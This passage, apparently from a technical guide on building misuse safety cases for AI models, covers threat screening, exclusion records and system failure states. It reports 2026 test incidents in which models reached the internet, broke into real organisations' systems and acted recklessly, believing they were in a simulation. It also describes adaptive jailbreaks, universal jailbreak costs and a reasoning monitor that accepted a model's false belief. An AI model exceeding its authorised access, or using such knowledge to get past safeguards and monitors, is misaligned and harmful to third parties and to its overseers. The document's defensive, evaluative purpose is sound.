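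The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers consider each level of access, from a limited interface to the weights, and find the lowest one at which a red team succeeds. This saves work, because an actor who succeeds through the public interface would normally succeed with the weights too. However, the routes can't be ranked on a single scale, since a vetted account may give more help than a public one but be much harder to get. The writer should use the lowest successful level to decide what to test first, and still list every route the developer offers.

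Theft needs its own row in the list. The U.S. institute distinguishes unauthorised *use*, such as a paying customer's jailbreak, from unauthorised *access*, such as breaking in to take the weights. Companies often give these problems to different teams, so a safety case can miss misuse that follows from a theft. If a criminal group at OC3 steals the weights and publishes them, novices who could never have stolen them then have an open model. The list should therefore include "novice with leaked weights", along with the security team's estimate of how likely a leak is.

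### Step 5: Fix the period and allow for better tools

Clymer and colleagues forecast risk only one month ahead, and they call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long the developer needs to respond. A short period requires little forecasting, but it works only if the developer keeps testing and can restrict the model when the results get worse. It therefore suits a hosted service. Open weights need a much longer period because the developer can't recall them.

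The developer controls some changes, such as opening a fine-tuning interface or connecting the model to new software, and can promise to revise the range before making them. Outsiders can make other changes that the developer doesn't control. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out long tasks) and new ways to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards. The range needs to allow for these from the start.

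One way to set the allowance is to give the red team more money. If the cost of a given amount of help halves every six months, $30,000 will buy in a year what $120,000 buys today, so a red team that represents a novice with $30,000 next year should have $120,000 now. Extra money doesn't account for abilities that no one can buy yet. For those, the writer can raise the actor's assumed skill and test as if the novice had already had some training.

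### Step 6: Screen each combination by a written rule

Five pathways, six actors and five routes make 150 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. The writer needs a rule for dropping some of them, and should set it before anyone estimates what each would cost to defend against. Otherwise cost may influence the estimates of the threat, as GAO suspected when the NRC reduced the size of the vehicle bomb in its threat assumptions.

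Developers can screen by likelihood, severity or capability. A likelihood rule keeps the pairs that people will probably attempt, a severity rule keeps those that could do great harm, and a capability rule keeps those where the model gives real help. The table applies all three to invented figures for six pairs in an unspecified field. The likelihood rule requires at least one attempt a year. The severity rule requires at least 100 units of harm per success, where a unit could be a death or a sum of money. The capability rule requires that the model, with its safeguards off, raise the actor's chance of success by at least two percentage points. The added harm is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the harm per success and the increase in the chance of success.

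| Actor and route | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Increase in chance of success (points) | Added harm a year | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, public interface | 50 | 10 | 3 | 15 | Likelihood, capability |
| Experienced petty criminal, public interface | 400 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Likelihood |
| Small group with a specialist, developer interface | 2 | 500 | 1 | 10 | Likelihood, severity |
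| Novice, fine-tuning | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0.4 | Capability |
| Rogue employee of a vetted customer | 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 5 | Severity, capability |
| State service, stolen weights | 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Severity |

Each rule keeps a different three of the six pairs. Of the 32.65 units of added harm, the likelihood rule covers 83%, the capability rule 62% and the severity rule 47%. Two careful developers could therefore look at the same facts and publish quite different ranges. The percentages don't show that the likelihood rule is best, because other figures would change the order.

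Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate. Serious attempts are rare, and the people who make them try to hide. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would understate how active the strongest actors are. The IAEA warns that motives are also hard to observe.

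A severity rule requires no guesses about what people want and keeps attention on the worst outcomes. But it excludes the novice using the public interface, the largest source of harm in the table, because each successful misuse does only modest damage. It also includes the state service, which gains little from the model.

Capability is the easiest to test, since the developer has the model and can measure how much it helps. As in the IAEA's screening, existing defences shouldn't count, so the developer must run the tests with the safeguards off. Goemans and colleagues screen this way, asking whether a model raises an actor to the level of a more skilled one. Their test may miss a small gain that matters a great deal because the actor is already dangerous. The specialist's group in the table gains only one point and would probably not move up a level, yet it accounts for almost a third of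 the added harm.

The U.S. institute recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of harm for each threat, including the possible number of malicious actors and how much the model adds to their existing tools. In the table, a rule that keeps every pair with at least one unit of added harm a year would keep four pairs and 98% of the total added harm. This is the best rule if the figures are sound. However, it would exclude the rogue employee pair if that employee is ten times less likely to act than estimated, and include the state service pair if that service is five times more active.

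As a practical compromise, the writer can start with capability and exclude only pairs where testing finds no meaningful help, then multiply the three figures for the rest, using the high end of each estimate. The rule should also limit the total harm from everything it excludes. A hundred pairs with 0.9 units each would all fall below a one-unit threshold, but excluding them would leave out 90 units, almost three times the total in the table.

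### Step 7: Record every exclusion

The U.S. institute asks developers to document their list of threats, how they chose it, why they think it covers enough, and how they will update it. A reviewer also needs to see what was left out. For each excluded combination of actor, route and resources, the writer should give the reason, the evidence, the date, the screening rule that removed it, and what would cause it to be reconsidered.

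The record should also identify who carries the remaining risk, which may be the developer if the risk is within its own threshold. Other organisations can help. The U.S. institute suggests that cloud providers protect the weights and that government agencies study sensitive risks in classified settings. The writer should list such an organisation as carrying the risk only if it has agreed to do so.

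For the state service in the table, the entry might read:

> The developer excluded this pair on 1 October 2026. With the safeguards off, the model added an estimated 0.1 percentage points to the service's chance of success. The remaining harm is about 0.25 units a year. No government has agreed to carry this risk, so the public carries it. The developer will reconsider the exclusion if a new version adds more than one percentage point.

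Publishing a full set of these entries could show attackers where nobody has tested the defences. The U.S. institute accepts that developers may have to limit what they share, in some cases giving details only to national security authorities. The public version can still list the classes of actor that the case excludes, since customers and neighbours need that information most.

### Requests that stand in for a pathway

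To test its safeguards against a listed combination, a developer needs requests for the red team to try. No set can include everything an attacker might ask, so Clymer and colleagues use a representative sample, with requests from every stage of the harm pathway in the proportions a real attacker would produce. Experts and studies of how people use the model for similar work can help set those proportions.

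The people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the sample, or they may build filters that block those requests and little else. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to the red team. The developer can replace them with safer ones but has to justify the swap, for instance by showing that it trains the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. The U.S. institute adds that a substitute should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, counting any difficulty the safeguards add.

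Sampling works when the safeguards treat similar requests similarly. If the red team tries 300 randomly chosen requests and gets help with none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the red team would succeed with fewer than 1% of all such requests. The figure applies only to the kind of request in the sample and to people no better at evasion than the red team.

Clymer and colleagues warn that a representative sample is hard to build when many routes lead to a harm, because the sample may miss some of them. A developer can then use the unusually easy stand-in tasks described earlier instead.

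They also find this kind of safety case hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. A red team that gets help with four requests out of 200 has a success rate of only 2%. That may be reassuring if an attacker needs a hundred answers, but the safeguards have failed if the attacker needs only one and it is among the four.

Averages can hide a similar problem between stages. In a sample of 100 requests, 90 might concern work that a novice could learn from textbooks, and ten the stage where novices usually get stuck. A red team that succeeds only with those ten scores 10%, although it has obtained all the help a novice needs from the model. Clymer and colleagues mention an alternative that scores the red team by its smallest number of successes in any category, to stop it from accumulating easy successes. In this example that score would be zero, which is even more misleading.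 The developer should report the results for each stage, alongside an estimate of how hard that stage is without the model.

A sample of requests is also specific to a type of actor. A novice may ask hundreds of basic questions, while a specialist may ask three narrow ones that never appear in a set built around novices. If a developer adds specialists to its range, it needs new requests as well as a stronger red team.

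## Listing the abnormal states of the AI system itself

The red-team results in a safety case usually come from a system that is working properly, with its classifiers running, its permissions correct, and no vetted customer's account taken over. An attacker may find the system in a different state, so the developer needs a list of the abnormal conditions the system could be in. Nuclear weapons designers similarly have to consider abnormal environments such as fires.

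One way to build the list is to take each factual statement in the safety case and suppose it is false. If the case relies on a classifier that scans every answer, the writer asks when an answer might go unscanned and what would happen then. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend finding the key assumptions in a misuse argument and stress-testing them for flaws. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls a specific reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". It advises developers to bring in outside challengers to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

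Some abnormal states are deliberate. Developers routinely switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and sometimes give these versions to outsiders. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards, for its tests. A safety case for the public service doesn't describe these versions, so they are easy to leave off the list.

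### What to show for each state

A developer can claim that an abnormal state will not occur, that someone will notice and end it within a stated time, or that the risk stays acceptable while it lasts. The table gives the most useful claim for seven common states.

| State | Claim | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier down or switched off | Risk stays acceptable | The service withholds answers until the classifier runs again |
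| Wrong permission setting | Noticed in time | An automatic check compares live settings with approved ones at fixed intervals |
| Test environment connected to the internet by mistake | Prevented | Someone tests the connection before every run, and a second barrier blocks outside traffic |
| Partner's deployment without the safeguards | Risk stays acceptable | The partner's own controls stop the actors in the range |
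| Compromised vetted account | Noticed in time | Monitoring suspends the account before a thief can get enough help |
| Fine-tuned copy | Risk stays acceptable | Red teams fail against fine-tuned copies with the outside filters running |
| Stolen weights | Prevented | Theft is unlikely enough that the expected harm fits within the case's limit |

For a classifier outage, the developer must also state who may override the block and for how long, since staff will be under pressure to restore service. The developer also needs evidence for every platform that carries the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models over several weeks, when Claude was available through Anthropic's own interface and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The bugs affected answer quality, not the safeguards,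 but they show how long a fault can last in a service with millions of users.

A wrong permission setting might give a version meant for testers to an ordinary customer, or to an employee who doesn't need it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. The post also says that outside cyber testers and some early-access partners use models with reduced cyber safeguards. A partner's contractual promise to use the model carefully is weak evidence. The developer needs to know what the partner has put in place to make up for the reduced safeguards, and whether anyone has tested it.

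Thieves target the accounts of trusted partners. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit (METR, 2026). The key gave access only to public models, and the thieves may have wanted only free computing. A key to a version with reduced safeguards would have let them skip most of the defences. If an account with that access can send 200 requests a day and the developer takes a day to notice a theft, the thief gets up to 200 answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many answers a thief needs to cause the harm.

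A fine-tuned copy of a model may have weaker refusals than the original, so the original's test results may not apply to it. But fine-tuning doesn't change a classifier that runs separately on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore rely on the classifier when the model has been fine-tuned, as long as the developer doesn't also count the model's refusals as a safeguard.

Weight theft is the hardest abnormal state to deal with because it is permanent: detecting it quickly helps the police, but the thief still has the model. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority, and giving other staff an interface for their ordinary work. They also propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly, so that even someone with a dangerous model could not do severe harm. A developer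 can't count on this in its safety case unless the patches are already in place.

The claims about the seven states must all be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber misuse case with seven components and found that, if the components were independent, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They think developers would find it very hard to reach such confidence, particularly for claims about future events. Designing the system so that a state cannot occur is therefore better than writing a persuasive argument about it.

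### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. These were failures of test conditions, not misuse by outsiders. The models were instructed to attack fictional targets in a simulation, and nobody asked them to attack a real organisation.

The fullest early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed that the test environments had no internet connection, and the models' instructions stated this. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In one test, the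 fictional target had the same name as a real website.

The models were also running without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public versions, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that testing without them is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The breaches therefore required two abnormal states at once, the deliberate removal of safeguards and an accidental failure of containment. In its August post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

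The other developers described much the same mistake. OpenAI reported that its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular gave them access. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta said it was investigating. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta includes questions about how the company authorises reduced safeguards in tests. Google confirmed that in May its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies it had mistaken for authorised targets, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that the model stopped after determining that the companies were real, and that the incidents caused no damage.

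Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents the developers disclosed to one issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's staff had chosen a fictional company name without realising that it matched a real web address, and internet access was unintentionally available. This explains the name clash, but internet access was probably open in other scenarios too, since Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios.

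Irregular disabled the affected test and says it has fixed the known faults. It plans to record each test's assumptions more clearly with its customers, and to recheck fictional names before each run because people register new web addresses all the time. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process.

Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests and resumed them under new rules. Testers must confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, watch the runs in real time, and state which targets are in scope. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access, which would be false if someone had left the connection open. The instruction would still apply in that case. For its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person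 if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) later concluded that the models had also been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, and had acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A developer should therefore test a model's judgement before counting it as a safeguard against a bad configuration.

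In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. Correct settings would not have prevented this incident. The range should therefore include authorised states, such as deliberate internet access, along with the name of whoever can approve them.

The incidents show that several well-funded developers were wrong about the state of their own systems, some of them for months. They are only indirect evidence about misuse. Anthropic's tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, and nothing suggests that an outsider could have used the unprotected models. We also can't estimate from these incidents how often a public service loses its safeguards.

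### How long a state can last

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed environment. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest of the three dated from April. A U.S. House of Representatives letter to the company points out that this incident went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Google detected its May incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

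Anthropic took months to notice an abnormal state, then hours to respond. If a developer promises to end an abnormal state within a day, it should count that day from when the state begins, not from when someone discovers it.

Even a short promise of this kind can make a large difference. Suppose novices try to misuse a service 50 times a year, spread evenly. Four classifier outages a year, each lasting four hours, would coincide with about 0.09 attempts a year. A wrong permission setting that occurs once every two years and goes unnoticed for 90 days each time would coincide with about six attempts a year, almost 70 times as many.

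Looking for harmful behaviour is a slow way to discover such a state. In its first review, Anthropic found six runs with a breach among 141,006. A random tenth of those runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. Irregular puts the rate of breaches at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs were also full of the simulated attacks that the tests called for. Testing the network connection is much simpler, and could have found the fault even in runs where the model never left the simulation.

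Staff also have to act on alerts. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A reviewer should therefore ask how long an abnormal state lasts, as measured in drills where the developer creates a harmless version of the fault without telling the staff on duty.

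### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a service has two safeguards, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. But if every failure comes from a single cause that disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, both are down for the same 88 hours.

Most systems fall in between, and a small shared cause can account for most joint failures, as with the two strong links in a nuclear weapon. If a tenth of each safeguard's downtime comes from a fault that disables both, they are out together about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, which is 11 times the figure for independent safeguards. A third safeguard exposed to the same fault would barely help, because that fault would still disable all three 0.1% of the time.

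To find shared causes, the developer can list what each safeguard depends on, such as a login service, a data centre, a settings file or a particular member of staff. Any item that appears under two safeguards is a possible common cause. The developer can then switch off each shared item in a test copy of the service and see which safeguards stop.

Some shared causes of failure are harder to see on a diagram. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the 2026 incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. The model's restraint and the monitor's warning would have failed for the same reason, even though the model and the monitor were separate software. A monitor that checked only network traffic would not have had this weakness, though it could have had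 others.

A supplier can be a common cause of failure across a whole industry. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Irregular told the four developers of the problem in late July, after which they disclosed it separately. Before then, the fact that three competitors used the same tester without reporting any trouble would have been poor evidence that the tester's environment was sound, since all four developers relied on it and none had noticed the fault.

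### Attackers who wait for an outage

These calculations assume that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker may wait until a safeguard is down. If novices make 50 attempts a year and the safeguard is down 1% of the time, an average of half an attempt a year would fall during an outage by chance. If a tenth of the novices can tell when the safeguard is down and wait for it, the average rises to about five and a half. If all of them can, all 50 attempts would fall during outages.

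An attacker waiting for a safeguard outage may not have to wait long. If outages occur at random four times a year on average, the chance of at least one is 63% in any three months and 98% in a full year. For a patient attacker, the number of outages matters more than their total length, provided each lasts long enough to get the help the attacker wants. A safety case that includes only the percentage of time a safeguard is running omits how often outages occur.

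An outage is also more useful to an attacker than an equal rate of random misses. If a classifier is always running but misses one harmful request in 100, an attacker who needs 50 answers would have to send about 5,000 requests and would risk losing the account long before getting them all. If the classifier is instead down 1% of the time, the attacker could get all 50 in one afternoon during an outage.

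Attackers may also try to cause an outage, for example by overloading a check until it stops responding. If the service then withholds its answers, they get no help with the harm they planned, but they have still shut down the service, which could be serious if a hospital depends on it. A developer that expects complaints about such shutdowns may be tempted to let answers through unchecked instead.

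As a compromise, the developer could switch during an outage to a weaker model for which it can make an inability argument. Ordinary users would get worse answers for a few hours, but an attacker who had waited for the outage would gain little. The developer would also have to show that whatever disabled the classifier wouldn't prevent the switch.

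## Bounding attackers who adapt to the defences

Some attackers simply wait for an outage, but an adaptive attacker studies what the defence blocks and changes method until something works. This undermines the usual way of estimating risk, which is to count how often the safeguards fail in tests and assume they will fail about as often in use.

### The average route and the weakest route

Suppose a harmful request can reach a model by ten routes, such as different languages or different products built on the model. The safeguards block 99% of attempts on nine of the routes, but the developer overlooked the tenth and left it open. If attempts fall equally on all ten, the average success rate is (9 × 1% + 100%) / 10, or 10.9%. This figure is right for accidents, which don't choose a route, but an attacker who finds the open route succeeds almost every time.

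The average success rate can also be much lower than this without any improvement in the safeguards. If only one test attempt in 1,000 uses the open route, the average is about 1.1%, but an attacker who finds that route still succeeds almost every time.

Attackers don't know at first which route is open, so they have to search. Someone who tries the ten routes in random order will need 5.5 tries on average to find the open one. If there were 10,000 routes, one open and the rest completely blocked, the search would take about 5,000 tries, and the developer would have many chances to notice it and close the account. A bound on an adaptive attacker is therefore mostly a claim about how long the search takes and how long the attacker can keep searching.

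Developers often publish averages. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success, and one who sent thirty would have a 93% chance. We can't tell from the average alone whether the true chance is higher or lower, because real attempts aren't independent and attackers must also get past classifiers and account checks.

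Safeguards also vary in strength across subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his red team at the UK AI Security Institute needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. Averaging the two times would hide this difference, so a safety case should report a separate result for each harm pathway, based on the easiest route the testers found.

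### Twelve defences retested

The best evidence on adaptation comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences for language models. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had mostly relied on a fixed set of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence and improved it after failed attempts. They used human attackers and automated methods, including reinforcement learning and a search in which one model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts.

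Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attacks. Two that add instructions to the model's input let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. A model trained to resist attacks failed against 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

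A safety case can easily repeat the original tests' mistake of relying on fixed attacks. On one model, GPT-5 Mini, the standard fixed attack never succeeded, whether or not the researchers added a defence. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. A developer that had run only the fixed attack would have seen no successful attacks and missed this vulnerability.

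The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the best single person in 75%. Together, the participants beat all 29, even though most individual submissions failed. The success rate per submission would therefore have been a poor guide to whether anyone would get through. Against one defence, it was no more than 2.4% on any of the six models in the contest.

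These results don't transfer directly to a misuse case. Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads to make the model act against its user. The other two dealt with users who want harmful help. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plentiful computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The study is strong evidence that fixed tests mislead, but much weaker evidence about whether a novice with limited money would succeed against a commercial service that combines several safeguards and bans accounts.

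### Five ways to set a bound

A safety case can't list every method an adaptive attacker might invent. It can limit something other than the methods, but any such limit depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Bound | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the attacker's resources and allow any technique | Money and time largely determine success | Someone automates the attack or shares it |
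| Assume the safeguards are gone | Tests draw out nearly everything the model can do | Testers miss part of its ability, or the model is too capable to pass |
| Test with a red team at least as able, informed and paid as the actors covered | Testers search much as attackers would | Attackers outnumber or outlast the testers |
| Extrapolate rare failures to the scale of deployment | Future requests resemble the test requests | Attackers choose requests unlike those in the sample |
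| Assume a breach and limit the harm before repair | The harm takes longer than the repair | Attackers act quickly or save the answers |

### Limiting resources instead of techniques

A range that covers "novices with less than $30,000" includes any method such a person could afford, even one that nobody has invented yet. The developer therefore needs to know how much an attack costs.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, though the work is getting harder for some systems. The report compares two models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse, which is among the best defended subjects. Experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first model, but more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak for the second, about 40 times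 as much effort.

More recently, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The Decoder reports that it took six hours to develop, which is similar to the higher of those figures. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team using its own software to send another system thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed.

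A novice may still be able to afford seven hours of expert work. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost $1,400, less than a twentieth of the novice's budget. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, so this estimate depends on whether the novice could find an expert willing to do the work or buy a jailbreak an expert had already made. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

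Some systems are much cheaper to attack than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, put four models through the same tests to estimate what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A novice with $30,000 could pay $300 a hundred times over. An attacker can also choose between companies, as well as between routes into one company's model.

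Developers can't count on more capable models being harder to attack. In data from a public contest, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack; ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The main weakness of a resource bound is that the resources an attack requires can fall suddenly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems, so a count of expert hours may overstate the effort an attacker needs. A developer should estimate the money an attack requires as well as the hours, include the cheapest automated method it knows of, and date the estimate.

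### Assuming the safeguards are gone

In an inability argument, the developer tests the model with its safeguards off. The developer then doesn't have to estimate how ingenious attackers will be, because no jailbreak can elicit a capability the model lacks.

This bound is only as good as the testers' attempts to draw out the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The institute tested it without the public version's protections against cyberattacks. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute described the results as a minimum and believes the model can do more.

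An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt at the same test. A developer whose inability argument relied on Sol's failures would have had to abandon it within a few model generations. The specialists who made the prediction had designed the test, which is a reason to be modest about how long any such argument will last.

For a model that does offer serious help, the bound is valid but usually too high to support the case by itself, because it assumes that every safeguard fails permanently. It still shows how much the case depends on the safeguards. If the unprotected model would add 15 units of harm a year and the limit is ten, the safeguards need to remove only a third of that harm. If it would add 10,000, they need to remove 99.9%, and no test of an adaptive attacker could support such a claim with much confidence.

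### A red team that matches the attackers

Clymer and colleagues propose two groups of testers to make the red team at least as capable as the attackers. Contractors with a record of evading safeguards receive a flat wage and a bonus for raising the risk estimate. Members of the public can join a bounty programme that pays only for requests they get the model to fulfil. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer or gain from the model's release, since that would reward them for failing to break the safeguards. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest from growing bored or careless.

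That last rule may be a mistake. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the best of the people who tried all 29 scenarios failed on about seven, and others beat all of those. A tester with a low total score may still be the only one who would have found a particular route. Clymer and colleagues also want a diverse team, and a developer could reconcile the two aims by dropping people who have stopped trying and keeping those who find unusual routes, even if rarely.

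Testers' access matters as much as their pay. The testers in the example case may send any input, start with the easiest requests, and resubmit an answer until a grader accepts it. This makes the test harder on the safeguards, because a real novice has no grader and may not know which answers are right. The testers also need whatever information about the safeguards attackers will have. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, one defence relied partly on a hidden step. An automated search beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when given its full design. If a developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards after release, the red team should have that description before the test.

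Account bans need separate treatment, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends little time on the rest of the defence. Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open in the main test and add a time penalty whenever the system would have banned the tester. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Hired testers obey the law but attackers may not, so in the example case, the part of the bound that accounts for illegal methods comes from expert judgement instead of testing.

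### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the red team works for 3,000 hours and never succeeds. If successes occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3,000*r*). This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.001, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one success per 1,000 hours. For any test with no successes, dividing three by the number of hours gives approximately the same 95% upper bound on the hourly rate.

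This result is weaker than it sounds. If attackers spend 100,000 hours on the model after release, a rate of 0.001 successes per hour would give them 100 successes. A popular service could easily reach that total with 10,000 people spending ten hours each. To show with the same confidence that attackers would succeed less than once in 100,000 hours, the red team would need 300,000 hours without a success, or about 167 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

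The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the attacks. If 300 testers spend ten hours each, they reach 3,000 hours without anyone attempting an attack that takes 40 hours of sustained work. The result gives no information about such an attack, however many short sessions the developer adds. Developers should report how the hours were divided, including the longest time that any person or team spent on the problem.

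Anthropic's tests of its classifiers are the best known of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters around a model, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about harmful and permitted content, so that they could retrain the filters when the threats changed. According to the paper's title, the system withstood "thousands of hours of red teaming".

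A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presented a replacement. The older system evaluated answers in isolation, which left weaknesses, so the new one evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Lightweight classifiers check all the traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The system uses a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full conversation classifier on everything, and it refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. The lightweight classifiers are especially important because the others never examine an exchange that the lightweight ones pass.

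Red teams attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. By the shortcut, the rate of such successes is below about 1.8 per 1,000 hours. This bound applies only to attacks that answer all eight questions. An attacker who needs three answers could succeed with an attack that this test counts as a failure, so the developer would also need to report partial successes.

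Developers can add many more hours by automating the search. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. It continues the automated search after release, and it also reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are more valuable because old jailbreaks are a fixed test, the kind that misled the developers of the 12 defences.

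A chip-hour can't simply replace a tester's hour in the formula. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search could make 800 attempts at each scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They suspect that more independent runs would have helped more than longer ones. Automated attackers can also learn to score well without achieving anything harmful, so people have to check the results. Nasr and colleagues conclude more generally that testing can't prove a defence robust and can only show that strong attempts to break it failed.

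### Extrapolating rare failures

A developer can learn more from a test in which nothing went wrong by measuring how close each query came to producing harmful behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce such behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high the probability will be for the worst query when the model receives far more of them. The method is extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

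Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the worst has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. If the highest probabilities in the sample show that the worst-case probability rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a million queries will have about a one-in-1,000 chance. Sending that query 1,000 times would give a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced only safe answers, and so would not have revealed this risk.

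The forecast holds only if the sample captures the extremes and future queries resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues hope that historical queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier usage or small trial releases. They also propose updating the forecast as real traffic arrives, which would reduce the effect of changes in what people ask.

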